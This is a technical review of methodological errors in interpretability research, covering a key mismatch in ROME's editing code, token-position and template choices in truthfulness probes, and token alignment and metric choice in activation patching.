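Here kᵘ is the key for the subject without any prefix. The code used it in two places and the averaged key k̄ in the others. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch.

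The mistake was easy to miss because the edit still worked on the test prompt. Multiplying W_code by kᵘ also gives exactly v*, so the edited model would usually produce the new answer when asked about the subject without a prefix.

### Why one update could become enormous

The denominator in the published formula is the squared length of k̄, weighted by C⁻¹, so it is always positive and, for an ordinary key, well above zero. The released code instead divides by a weighted dot product of two different vectors. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, this product is close to zero and the whole update becomes very large.

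Here is a two-dimensional example with invented numbers. Let C be the identity matrix, k̄ = (3, 0) and kᵘ = (0.1, 3), and suppose the required change in the value has length 1 in both versions.

| Quantity | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 9 | 0.3 |
| Size of the update to W | 0.33 | 10 |
| Change in the value for an unrelated key (2, 1) | 0.67 | 20 |

The update acts only on a key's component along C⁻¹k̄. Since kᵘ has almost no component in that direction, the code needs a huge update to change the value for kᵘ by 1. The unrelated key has a normal component in that direction, so its value changes by 20. Changes like this overwrite the facts and grammar that depend on such keys.

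Yang and colleagues measured this in three models. They compared 1,000 randomly chosen normal edits from CounterFact with edits that had made a model collapse. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal on ordinary text, so a higher number means worse predictions. C-ROME, their corrected version, uses k̄ everywhere.

| Model | Mean denominator, normal edits | Mean denominator, collapse edits | Perplexity before editing | Highest perplexity after one collapse edit, released code | Same, C-ROME |
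|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 69 | 26,085 | 71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49 | 25,909 | 52 |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33 | 10,575 | 33 |

The numerators differed much less than the denominators. In GPT-2-XL, for example, the average numerator was about twice as large for collapse edits, while the denominator was 240 times smaller. After such an edit, a model might repeat one word endlessly. Before anyone traced these edits to the code, researchers had called them "disabling edits" and described them as a weakness of ROME.

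The two keys are nearly perpendicular only in special cases. In almost all of the collapse edits for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. A token in that position can attend only to itself, and its activations in these models are very different from those at later positions. Adding a prefix moves the subject to a later position, so k̄ is a typical key but kᵘ is not.

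Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 avoided the problem on these subjects because their tokenisers add a start marker, which takes the first position. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, those models collapsed too. Llama-2-7b also has 21 collapse cases of its own among CounterFact's 21,919 facts, all with subjects that end in a full stop. The team did not find out why.

### What consistent keys repaired

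Gupta and colleagues tested two corrections. Their r-ROME uses the prefixed average k̄ throughout, as C-ROME does, and p-ROME uses the unprefixed key kᵘ throughout. They made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then one after another in the same model. The last four columns of the table show the results of the successive edits.

| Version | Overall score, separate edits | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Unrelated facts | Overall score |
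|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 89.32 | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 92.22 | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 91.42 | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

With separate edits, the fault barely affects the overall score, because each edit starts from an undamaged model and few edits cause a collapse. In GPT-2-XL, the released code scored slightly higher than r-ROME (89.35 against 89.18). With successive edits, the difference is large, because a single collapse ruins the model for every later test.

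These scores measure how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a broken model should score about 50. Models edited with the released code score not far above that on any measure. Both corrections preserved the edited facts well, and r-ROME also kept GPT-J's performance on general language tasks from collapsing. But 5,000 successive edits with r-ROME still did a great deal of damage, since the score on unrelated facts was 59.52, compared with 80.62 after separate edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance continues to decline at this scale.

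The 2025 tests on QAEdit used the corrected ROME, so the mismatch does not explain its low scores there. After 1,000 successive edits, its reliability was at most 0.114 under the usual scoring and 0.001 under ordinary question answering. By contrast, the score after 5,000 edits in GPT-J was 97.92. The GPT-J test was easier because it only compared two answers, but that can't fully explain the gap, since the new answers were on average 72 percentage points more probable than the old ones. The different models and datasets probably account for much of the rest.

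Using k̄ everywhere, as C-ROME does, stopped the collapses but exposed a failure that the mismatch had concealed. On the facts that had caused the collapses, the edits usually didn't work. When Yang and colleagues tested the edited prompts without a prefix, only 5% of these edits succeeded in GPT-2-XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7b, compared with more than 90% for normal facts. C-ROME attaches the new value to k̄, but an unprefixed prompt produces kᵘ, which for these subjects is very different from k̄.

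Putting one of the random texts from the editing stage in front of the test prompt raised success to 100%, 100% and 91%, but reworded prompts still succeeded in only 17% to 33% of cases. The added text is a workaround, because someone who begins a question with the subject's name would still get the old answer.

In principle, p-ROME avoids this because it attaches the new value directly to kᵘ, but it may have a different problem with the same subjects. Yang and colleagues found that in GPT-2-XL, the activations of different first tokens are tightly clustered in the layer that ROME edits. An edit attached to one first-token key could therefore affect prompts that begin with a different word. Gupta and colleagues did not report p-ROME's results separately for these subjects.

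## Truthfulness probes: which token is read

The mismatch in ROME's code did so much harm because the same word can have very different activations in different positions. Position matters for probes too, because a probe typically reads the activation of a single chosen token.

A truthfulness probe predicts either whether a statement in the input is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. To train one, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model on each text, and save the activation at one layer and one token position. They then fit weights that separate the two labels. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the usual formula for detecting wrong answers:

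P(wrong) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the saved activation, w is the vector of learned weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. Training the probe does not change the model. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers often call w a truth direction. They usually report an AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

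The choice of token matters because an activation can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the activation at "is" cannot reflect that the model then wrote "Hartford". The activation at "city" can, but by then the model is predicting the rest of the description, and information about the answer may be weaker.

### Reading the exact answer

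Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared these positions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama 3 8B. They used ten datasets and did not restrict the length of the models' answers. For each position, they trained a logistic regression and picked the layer that worked best on validation data.

The new position in their comparison was the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in the sentence above. They define it as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the response is correct, regardless of what follows. They found it automatically, using simple rules when the possible answers formed a fixed list. For open questions, the code searched the response for the reference answer. If it was not there, Mistral-7b-Instruct extracted the short answer in up to five attempts, and the code checked that the extracted text appeared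 in the response. They dropped questions with no valid extraction.

The table shows AUCs for the instruction-tuned models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), a test of whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias) and mathematics problems (Math).

| Token read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
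| Second-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer gives the best result in every column, but its lead over the last token of the response ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. The token just after the answer did about as well as the answer's last token, while the answer's first token and the token before it did worse. Reading one token too early would therefore lower the result more than reading one token too late.

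For open questions, the method of finding the answer depends on the label, which may be a flaw. The code finds most correct answers by matching the reference text, but uses Mistral to extract wrong ones. If Mistral tends to mark a longer or shorter stretch of text, a probe could use that difference. Orgad and colleagues chose this method for efficiency and note that a model could extract every answer instead. The flaw probably doesn't explain the main result, because probing at the exact answer also worked clearly better on Winobias, where right and wrong answers can be located in the same way from a short list of candidates.

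### Do later studies agree?

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) agree in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that the last token of a response is often a poor choice. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated itself until it reached the 30-token limit. The last token was "of", partway through the second repetition.

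But they object that finding the exact answer requires the reference answer or a second model, and neither is practical for checking live answers. They propose reading the last token of the first sentence instead. This improved every detection method they tried and helped Llama much more than Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stops after one sentence. They also report that the rule consistently makes correct and wrong answers easier to separate, but one of their two measures of separation fell slightly on one of the five datasets.

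The first-sentence rule can fail when a response's first sentence contradicts its final answer, as in one of the paper's examples. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No." and ended with "So the answer is yes". If the label comes from the final answer, the rule pairs the activation for "No." with the label for "yes". Models that reason before they answer would often cause this problem.

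Some detectors have to work before the model has answered. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from the question so that a system can send a difficult question to a stronger model without waiting for an answer. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this gave an AUC of 0.873, against 0.940 when the probe also used the answer. Adding the answer raised the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.07. This supports Orgad and colleagues' finding that answers carry extra information, but also shows that a probe can predict a lot without them. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) learns how much weight to give each prompt token instead of choosing a single one, and reports that this generally beats a linear probe.

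A probe applied at the exact answer may detect different things for different questions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question in 12 models, which changed some of the probe's predictions but not others. The team sorted examples into two groups by whether the prediction changed, so the groups differ partly by construction. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which the team removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. Predictions shifted a great deal in the group that had changed before and barely moved in the other. A probe may therefore be checking the answer against the question in some cases and recognising a typical wrong answer in others.

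### Labels for words that are not yet true or false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make a more basic objection to last-token probes. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until "Latvia" appears. When they applied last-token probes to every token of a statement, the probes gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of". They tested 16 models on three datasets, and true-or-false probes did much worse when the label came from the highest-scoring token anywhere in the sentence.

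That is a harsh test, because the probes were trained only on last tokens and a single stray high score can decide the result. The result does not prove that the probes' labels at the last token are wrong. In the same study, a last-token probe with a third class for "neither true nor false" performed about as well as the new method on the type of statement used in training, although it transferred less well to other types. The last token evidently carries information about truth. The objection applies much more strongly to using a last-token probe to scan a text word by word.

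Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method examines all the tokens in a statement and selects the informative ones. It still needs some information about position, because during training it accepts only tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". They also found that the true-or-false probes often confidently labelled statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Moving the probe to another token would not fix this, because the probe has no class for statements about which the model has no information.

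### Three ways to read the wrong token

All these studies assume the code reads the token its author intended. The three examples below use invented texts and token splits. In each example, the code runs without an error message.

**Padding.** The code pads the shorter of two statements on the right and then reads index −1, the last position.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
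| Statement 1 | Riga | is | not | in | Peru | . |
| Statement 2 | Riga | is | in | Latvia | . | padding |

Index −1 returns the full stop for statement 1 and padding for statement 2. The probe may still do better than guessing, because the activation at a padding position can draw on the real tokens before it. Padding can also leak the label. If most true statements in the dataset are longer than the false ones, the probe can do better than guessing just by detecting whether the activation comes from a padding position.

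The correct position is the last token that isn't padding, as *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies. Some scripts use the end-of-text marker as padding, so code that searches by token ID and skips all padding would also skip a genuine end marker. Storing each text's length before padding avoids this. Padding on the left makes index −1 correct, but it shifts every position that the code counts from the start.

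Suppose a probe reads the country name at a fixed offset, index −2, because every statement ends in a full stop. If someone later adds a line break to the template, the country name may no longer be at that index.

| Index | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old template | is | in | Latvia | . |
| New template | in | Latvia | . | line break |

Index −2 now returns the full stop. The offset can also vary within one dataset. If a response ends naturally, it may finish with an end marker, and index −2 then gives the last visible token. A response that reaches the length limit has no end marker, so index −2 gives the token before the last visible one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama often ran to the limit and Mistral usually stopped by itself, so a measured difference between two such models could come from reading different token positions.

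**A text search.** The prompt is "Capital: Hartford or Boston?" and the model answers "Hartford." The code searches the whole text for the answer.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Capital | : | Hartford | or | Boston | ? | Hartford | . |

The search stops at position 2, in the question, but the answer is at position 6. The activation at position 2 reflects only "Capital: Hartford" and would be the same whatever the model answered. A probe could still learn which names tend to be correct, and so produce a believable score. Starting the search after the prompt prevents this error. A failed search can also go unnoticed, because Python's "find" method returns −1 when there is no match, and code that uses −1 as an index gets the last item instead of an error.

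A string search can produce wrong labels as well as wrong token positions. Bhatnagar and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers because a model may mention the correct answer while reasoning and then settle on another, which string matching would mark as correct. Orgad and colleagues mostly used string matching, and counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared before any wrong one. They checked the results by hand and found this rule accurate in almost all cases, except on one dataset, where they used a model to label the answers instead.

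A probe can have any of these errors and still score an AUC above 0.5. With Mistral on TriviaQA, reading the end of the response instead of the exact answer still gave 0.71, which a researcher could easily mistake for the correct result of a mediocre probe. Activation patching can have the same errors, and it also needs token positions that correspond between two prompts.

### When the template reveals the label

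A probe that reads the right token can still learn to detect the prompt template instead of truthfulness if true and false items come from different templates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dataset has equal numbers of true and false items. 90% of the true items are plain statements that end in a full stop, and 90% of the false items use a quiz template that ends in "Answer:". A probe that detects only the template will be right 90% of the time. Testing on held-out items won't expose the problem, because they have the same imbalance. The template is especially easy to detect from the last token, since that token is part of it.

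*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) measured this effect in probes for a different property, whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and user chats, so the label and the format change together. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a test dataset. The probes read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of prompts they classified as tests.

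| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary use, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format matches label | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With the usual training data, the probe classified prompts by their format. Training on all four combinations removed that shortcut, and the same design would work for truth probes if every template contained both true and false items. The new probe still may not detect testing. All the ordinary-use prompts came from one collection of chats, ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did, so the probe could have learned to detect ShareGPT's topics.

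Stray text left in a template can also change the result. The model that rewrote the chat prompts sometimes filled in an answer. The usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice prompts as tests when they included these answers, but about 94% after Devbunova removed them. This may be because an answer at the end of the prompt changes the token the probe reads.

Probes can still learn a shortcut when both labels use the same template. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that the probes scored the false statement higher in nearly every true-false pair. They may have detected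 whether the city and country match, since a match makes an ordinary statement true but a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

### A colon, a full stop and the word "Answer"

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether asking the model to judge a statement changes the truth direction. One template contained only the statement, and the other added "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. They trained a separate probe on each template and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity.

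For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the longer prompts, sharply at certain layers for simple facts and more consistently for statements that required counting. However, including the question helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts, raising their performance from weak to a mean AUC of 0.96.

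The probes read the last token, which was a full stop in one template and a colon in the other, so the difference in punctuation might have caused the result. As a control, the team replaced the colon with a full stop, so that the longer prompt ended in "Answer." The directions hardly changed, especially in the later layers. This rules out the punctuation mark as the cause, but the team's other controls show that the text around it matters a great deal.

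| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | low |
| "Is the following correct?" | none | high |
| "Read the following sentence." or random words | "Answer:" | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

The third row is the most informative. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, removing "Answer:" has the same effect as keeping the whole prompt and reading the full stop at the end of the statement. Moving the probe back two tokens within one prompt therefore returns the direction close to that of the bare statement. So the full-stop control keeps the type of token the same but not its position relative to the statement.

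The abstract attributes the change in direction to the instruction, but the instruction had little effect on direction without the word "Answer" after the statement. Adding "Answer:" after irrelevant text caused part of the change. The instruction does seem to matter for transfer between tasks, because the irrelevant prompts gave roughly the same transfer as bare statements. A researcher who switched to the longer template and kept reading index −1 would change both the instruction and the token position, and could easily attribute the whole effect to the instruction.

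### When is a position wrong?

A position is wrong if the code reads a token the researcher did not intend, as in the padding, offset and search examples. Reading the end of the question, the exact answer or the last token can be defensible if the token has the same role in every item and can carry the information the researcher wants to measure.

A probe on the last prompt token can be used to predict whether a model is likely to fail on a question, but it cannot identify which of several sampled answers is correct. If a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right six times, the activation at the end of the prompt is identical in all ten runs, so even a correctly coded probe at that position could not separate the six correct answers from the four wrong ones.

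Other choices are hard to judge because papers do not report them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, rebuilt a published method for detecting whether a model recognises a test. The published descriptions did not state which layers to include, whether to drop the start marker and tokens that contain only white space, whether to shorten long prompts, or how to encode line breaks. Noël ran 12 versions of the code, all consistent with those descriptions. Differences between versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor and about ten times as much as differences between models.

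Noël's study was about awareness of testing, but researchers build many truth directions the same way, by subtracting the average activation for one label from the average for the other. Two teams following the same description could therefore report different scores for the same model, and neither could tell, without seeing the other's code, whether the other had made a mistake or a different choice.

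## Activation patching: token alignment and choice of metric

A probe can show that an activation carries some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers use activation patching to test whether it does. This involves two prompts, so the code has to match tokens between them, and the researcher has to choose a metric for the change in output.

### One patch, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching, which takes three runs, using a pair of prompts about landmarks.

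1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The answer should be "Paris".
2. Run it on the altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits. The answer should be "Rome".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the copied activation matters for the answer.

Researchers often take the logit difference (LD), here "Paris" minus "Rome", and scale it by the gap between the first two runs:

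recovery = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered)

For example, if the metric is 5 on the clean run, −3 on the altered run and 1 on the patched run, the patch recovers 4/8, or 50%, of the difference. The code repeats the patched run for each component being studied. These are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which transform the vector at a single position.

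### When position 7 is a subject in one prompt and a verb in the other

Copying an activation from one run to another makes sense only if the two positions have the same role. For example, in an invented tokenisation of the longer prompt "Every guide book agrees that the Eiffel Tower is in" and its counterpart about the Colosseum, positions 0 to 4 hold the same tokens.

| Position | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
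|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | the | Eiffel | Tower | is | in |
| Altered prompt | the | Colosseum | is | in | |

Code that patches position 7 copies the activation for "Tower" over the one for "is". The last token can still attend to position 7, so "Paris" may well become more likely, and a researcher who labels positions by the altered prompt would conclude that the model stores the location at the verb. Patching position 8 overwrites the activation at the last token, which predicts the answer, with the one for "is". Position 9 doesn't exist in the altered prompt, but patching it raises no error if the code has padded the prompts to equal length.

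Counting from the end would align "is", "in" and the last token of each subject. It would still pair "Eiffel" with "the".

The usual solution is to use only prompt pairs with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda replaced subjects with similar ones of equal token length. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from errors in a prompt, patches prompts with replaced or misspelt words but not prompts with missing or extra words, and excludes any pair whose token counts still differ. This avoids errors caused by unequal token counts, but the results cover only the remaining pairs. Because a misspelling often breaks a word into more tokens, those pairs may not contain typical misspellings.

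Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, avoid losing pairs by replacing the subject with a placeholder such as "x", repeated to match the subject's token count. The drawback is that the resulting prompt is unlike ordinary text.

Prompts with the same number of tokens can still be misaligned. "Eiffel Tower stands in" and "Colosseum is located in" could both have four tokens, but the second position would hold "Tower" in one and "is" in the other. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, therefore match stretches of text by role. A language model labels each stretch, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and the code adds up effects within each stretch. The method requires the same roles in the same order in every prompt, and a labelling mistake misaligns the prompts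 again. Haklay and colleagues discard labellings that break the format, but say they can't automatically remove those that fit the format but are wrong.

Faults in patching code occur in practice. An identity patch copies an activation back into the run it came from, so the output should not change. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), two of the five models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed an identity-patch check. The paper attributes the weak correlations in these two models to a corrupted patching signal. It is fair not to treat them as evidence against the findings, as the paper does, but they can't count as evidence for the findings either.

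### Noise, or another landmark?

Before 2023, researchers had no agreed way to alter a prompt. Meng and others, who created the ROME editing method, added random noise to the embeddings of the subject. This keeps the tokens in place, so the original and altered prompts align automatically. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement. They also compared three metrics: the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution differs from the clean run's. Their tasks were factual recall, working out which person receives something, completing a date range with a later year, completing Python documentation, and simple arithmetic.

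For factual recall they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and others had reported. With token replacement the peak hardly stood out. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

The choice of metric changed which token looked important. The table shows the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

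| How the prompt was altered | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and others argued that the model recalls a fact while processing the subject's last token. Results from three of the four combinations of corruption method and metric support this, but the middle tokens matter more when noise is used with the logit difference.

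Zhang and Nanda then studied a known circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and others had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads. Some of these heads, including head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), make the right answer less likely.

With token replacement, the logit difference detected head 11.10, which works against the answer, but probability missed it because "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered run. No patch could lower that by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and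 this metric also missed head 10.7, which works against the answer too, while the logit difference still detected both heads.

Head 0.10 helps the model notice that "John" appears twice, but when noise was used to corrupt the prompt, both probability and KL divergence indicated that the head harmed the answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's normal processing. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name they attend to gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement kept that pattern with the names swapped, while noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

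Almost every technique found all three heads that copy names when "Mary" and the first "John" were altered, but the techniques missed most of these heads when the second "John" was altered instead.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and the logit difference, but they don't call results obtained with noise illusory, and token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers have since mostly stopped using noise. Probability has stayed in use longer as a metric, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still ranks attention heads by how much they raise the probability of the expected token. This ranking could easily miss a head that suppresses the answer, though that matters less when the aim is to find heads that help.

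### What a rise of 2 in the logit difference is worth

If only two answers compete, the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference alone:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

The same rise of 2 then has very different effects on the probability.

| LD before | LD after | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10.1 |
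| 0 | 2 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is closer to how these models work. Each component adds a vector to a running total, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final total. A component can therefore add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but how much this changes the probability depends on what the other components have already added. On a plot of probability by layer, a steady rise in the logit difference can look like a sudden jump at the layer where the probability crosses 50%.

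No metric is safe in every case, however. Heimersheim and Nanda list these problems:

| Metric | When it misleads |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | The patch damages the model, which lowers the wrong answer and looks like recovery |
| Logit of the right answer | A component raises the logits of many tokens at once |
| Log-probability of the right answer | The answer is already nearly certain, or the patch raises right and wrong answers together |
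| Probability of the right answer | The same cases, and wherever the starting point changes the size of the effect |
| Accuracy or rank | A large effect stops just short of a threshold, or a small one crosses it |

An example with invented logits shows how the false recovery in the first row can arise with the logit difference, the metric Heimersheim and Nanda trust most. The clean run gives "Paris" 10 and "Rome" 4, and the altered run gives "Paris" 4 and "Rome" 10. A patch that disrupts the model leaves both at 2. The logit difference rises from −6 to 0, so the formula gives a recovery of 50%, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's logit separately, which here would show that the logit of "Paris" had fallen from 4 to 2.

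They are less consistent about the plain logit. In their summary table, they say it can separate a preference for one name from a general preference for names, but they correctly warn in the text that it picks up components that raise many logits. They recommend calculating several metrics, because this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

Accuracy is still useful for confirming a finished hypothesis, since researchers usually want to know whether the model gets the answer right. It is a poor metric for exploring because it changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. A patch that raises the difference from −3 to −0.1 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a much smaller increase from −0.1 to 0.1 turns a wrong answer into a right one.

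The direction of the copy can also hide a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and one neuron, which combines it with "Peace". If the code copies clean activations into an altered run of random words, copying the neuron's activation restores the answer, but copying the head's alone does not. If the code copies altered activations into the clean run, copying either component's activation breaks the answer. The first experiment tests whether a component is sufficient and the second tests whether it is necessary, so they are not interchangeable.

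### "New York", "New Delhi" and the first token

Patching code often scores an answer by the logit of its first token. Suppose the clean answer is "New York" and the altered answer is "New Delhi". Both begin with the token " New" (with a leading space), so the code subtracts a logit from itself and gets zero, whichever answer is more probable under the model. The recovery formula then divides zero by zero. Many programs store the result as a missing value, and if the code skips missing values when it averages, it leaves the pair out.

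The preference appears at the second token:

log P(New York) − log P(New Delhi) = log P(York | New) − log P(Delhi | New)

The probability of "New" cancels out because both answers begin with it. To compare "York" with "Delhi", the code adds "New" to the end of the prompt and reads the next row of the model's output. If "York" has a probability of 0.6 there and "Delhi" 0.01 (invented values), the true difference in natural-log probability is 4.1.

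A partial overlap is harder to notice because the code still returns a plausible number. When "New York" is compared with "Boston", the first tokens differ, but the logit for "New" also reflects "New Delhi", "New Orleans" and other phrases that start with it. In reading research, the same fault counted the probability of "marker" towards "mark". The prompts about John and Mary avoid it by using only single-token names. But a name or number that is one token for one model may be several for another. Haklay and colleagues could run the year-completion task on GPT-2 small but not on Llama 3 8B, whose tokeniser was incompatible with the set-up, probably because it groups digits in threes.

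Elhelo and colleagues had to handle such answers at scale. They asked whether a model stores a fact once, or separately for each way of asking about it. They searched for small sets of heads and neurons whose removal stops the model from giving a fact in one question format, such as fill-in-the-blank, but not in others. A response counts as correct if the model's most probable next token matches the first token of the answer. When it doesn't, the code tries several more lenient rules:

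- It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters.
- It accepts the token if either text is the beginning of the other and the match is at least two characters long, to allow for words that the tokeniser splits differently.
- It lets the model write three tokens and accepts the answer anywhere in them, so "Hmm, Paris" counts as "Paris".

These rules prevent a change of format from looking like a lost fact, the same error that reading only one variant of an answer letter can cause. But they can also accept wrong answers. Under the prefix rule, "bass" could count as "bassoon" and "Niger" as "Nigeria". A model that outputs "Par" as the start of "Paramaribo" could get credit for "Paris". A case-insensitive search for the answer anywhere in the output could find "Mali" inside "Somalia". Even without these rules, "New York" would pass as "New Delhi" because the first tokens match.

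A wrongly accepted answer makes removal look less harmful than it was. For the targeted fact, this works against the study's conclusion, so the accuracy drops Elhelo and colleagues report are if anything too small. For the other facts and formats, it hides damage and so favours the conclusion. In their example of official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, removal lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the target and by at most 8% elsewhere. Wrongly accepted answers would have to hide a great deal of damage to close that gap, but the 8% could be an underestimate.

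The other half of the study uses a stricter measure, which has the opposite weakness. Elhelo and colleagues used the probability of the answer's first token to find out when a model learns a fact during training, apparently without allowing for variants. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, a fact the model could already give in one format had not appeared in another when expected. In some of those cases, the model may have known the fact but written it differently. The team repeated the analysis with higher and lower probability thresholds, but this doesn't test for other spellings.

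### How faithful is a circuit?

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. Kevin Wang and others reported 87% for the circuit that completes "John gave a book to".

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of such method choices. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%.

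Disabling individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, lowered it, as did disabling components at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which disabled individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

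The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Kevin Wang and others averaged first, which is more stable but hides how much the prompts differ. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can come from errors in opposite directions.

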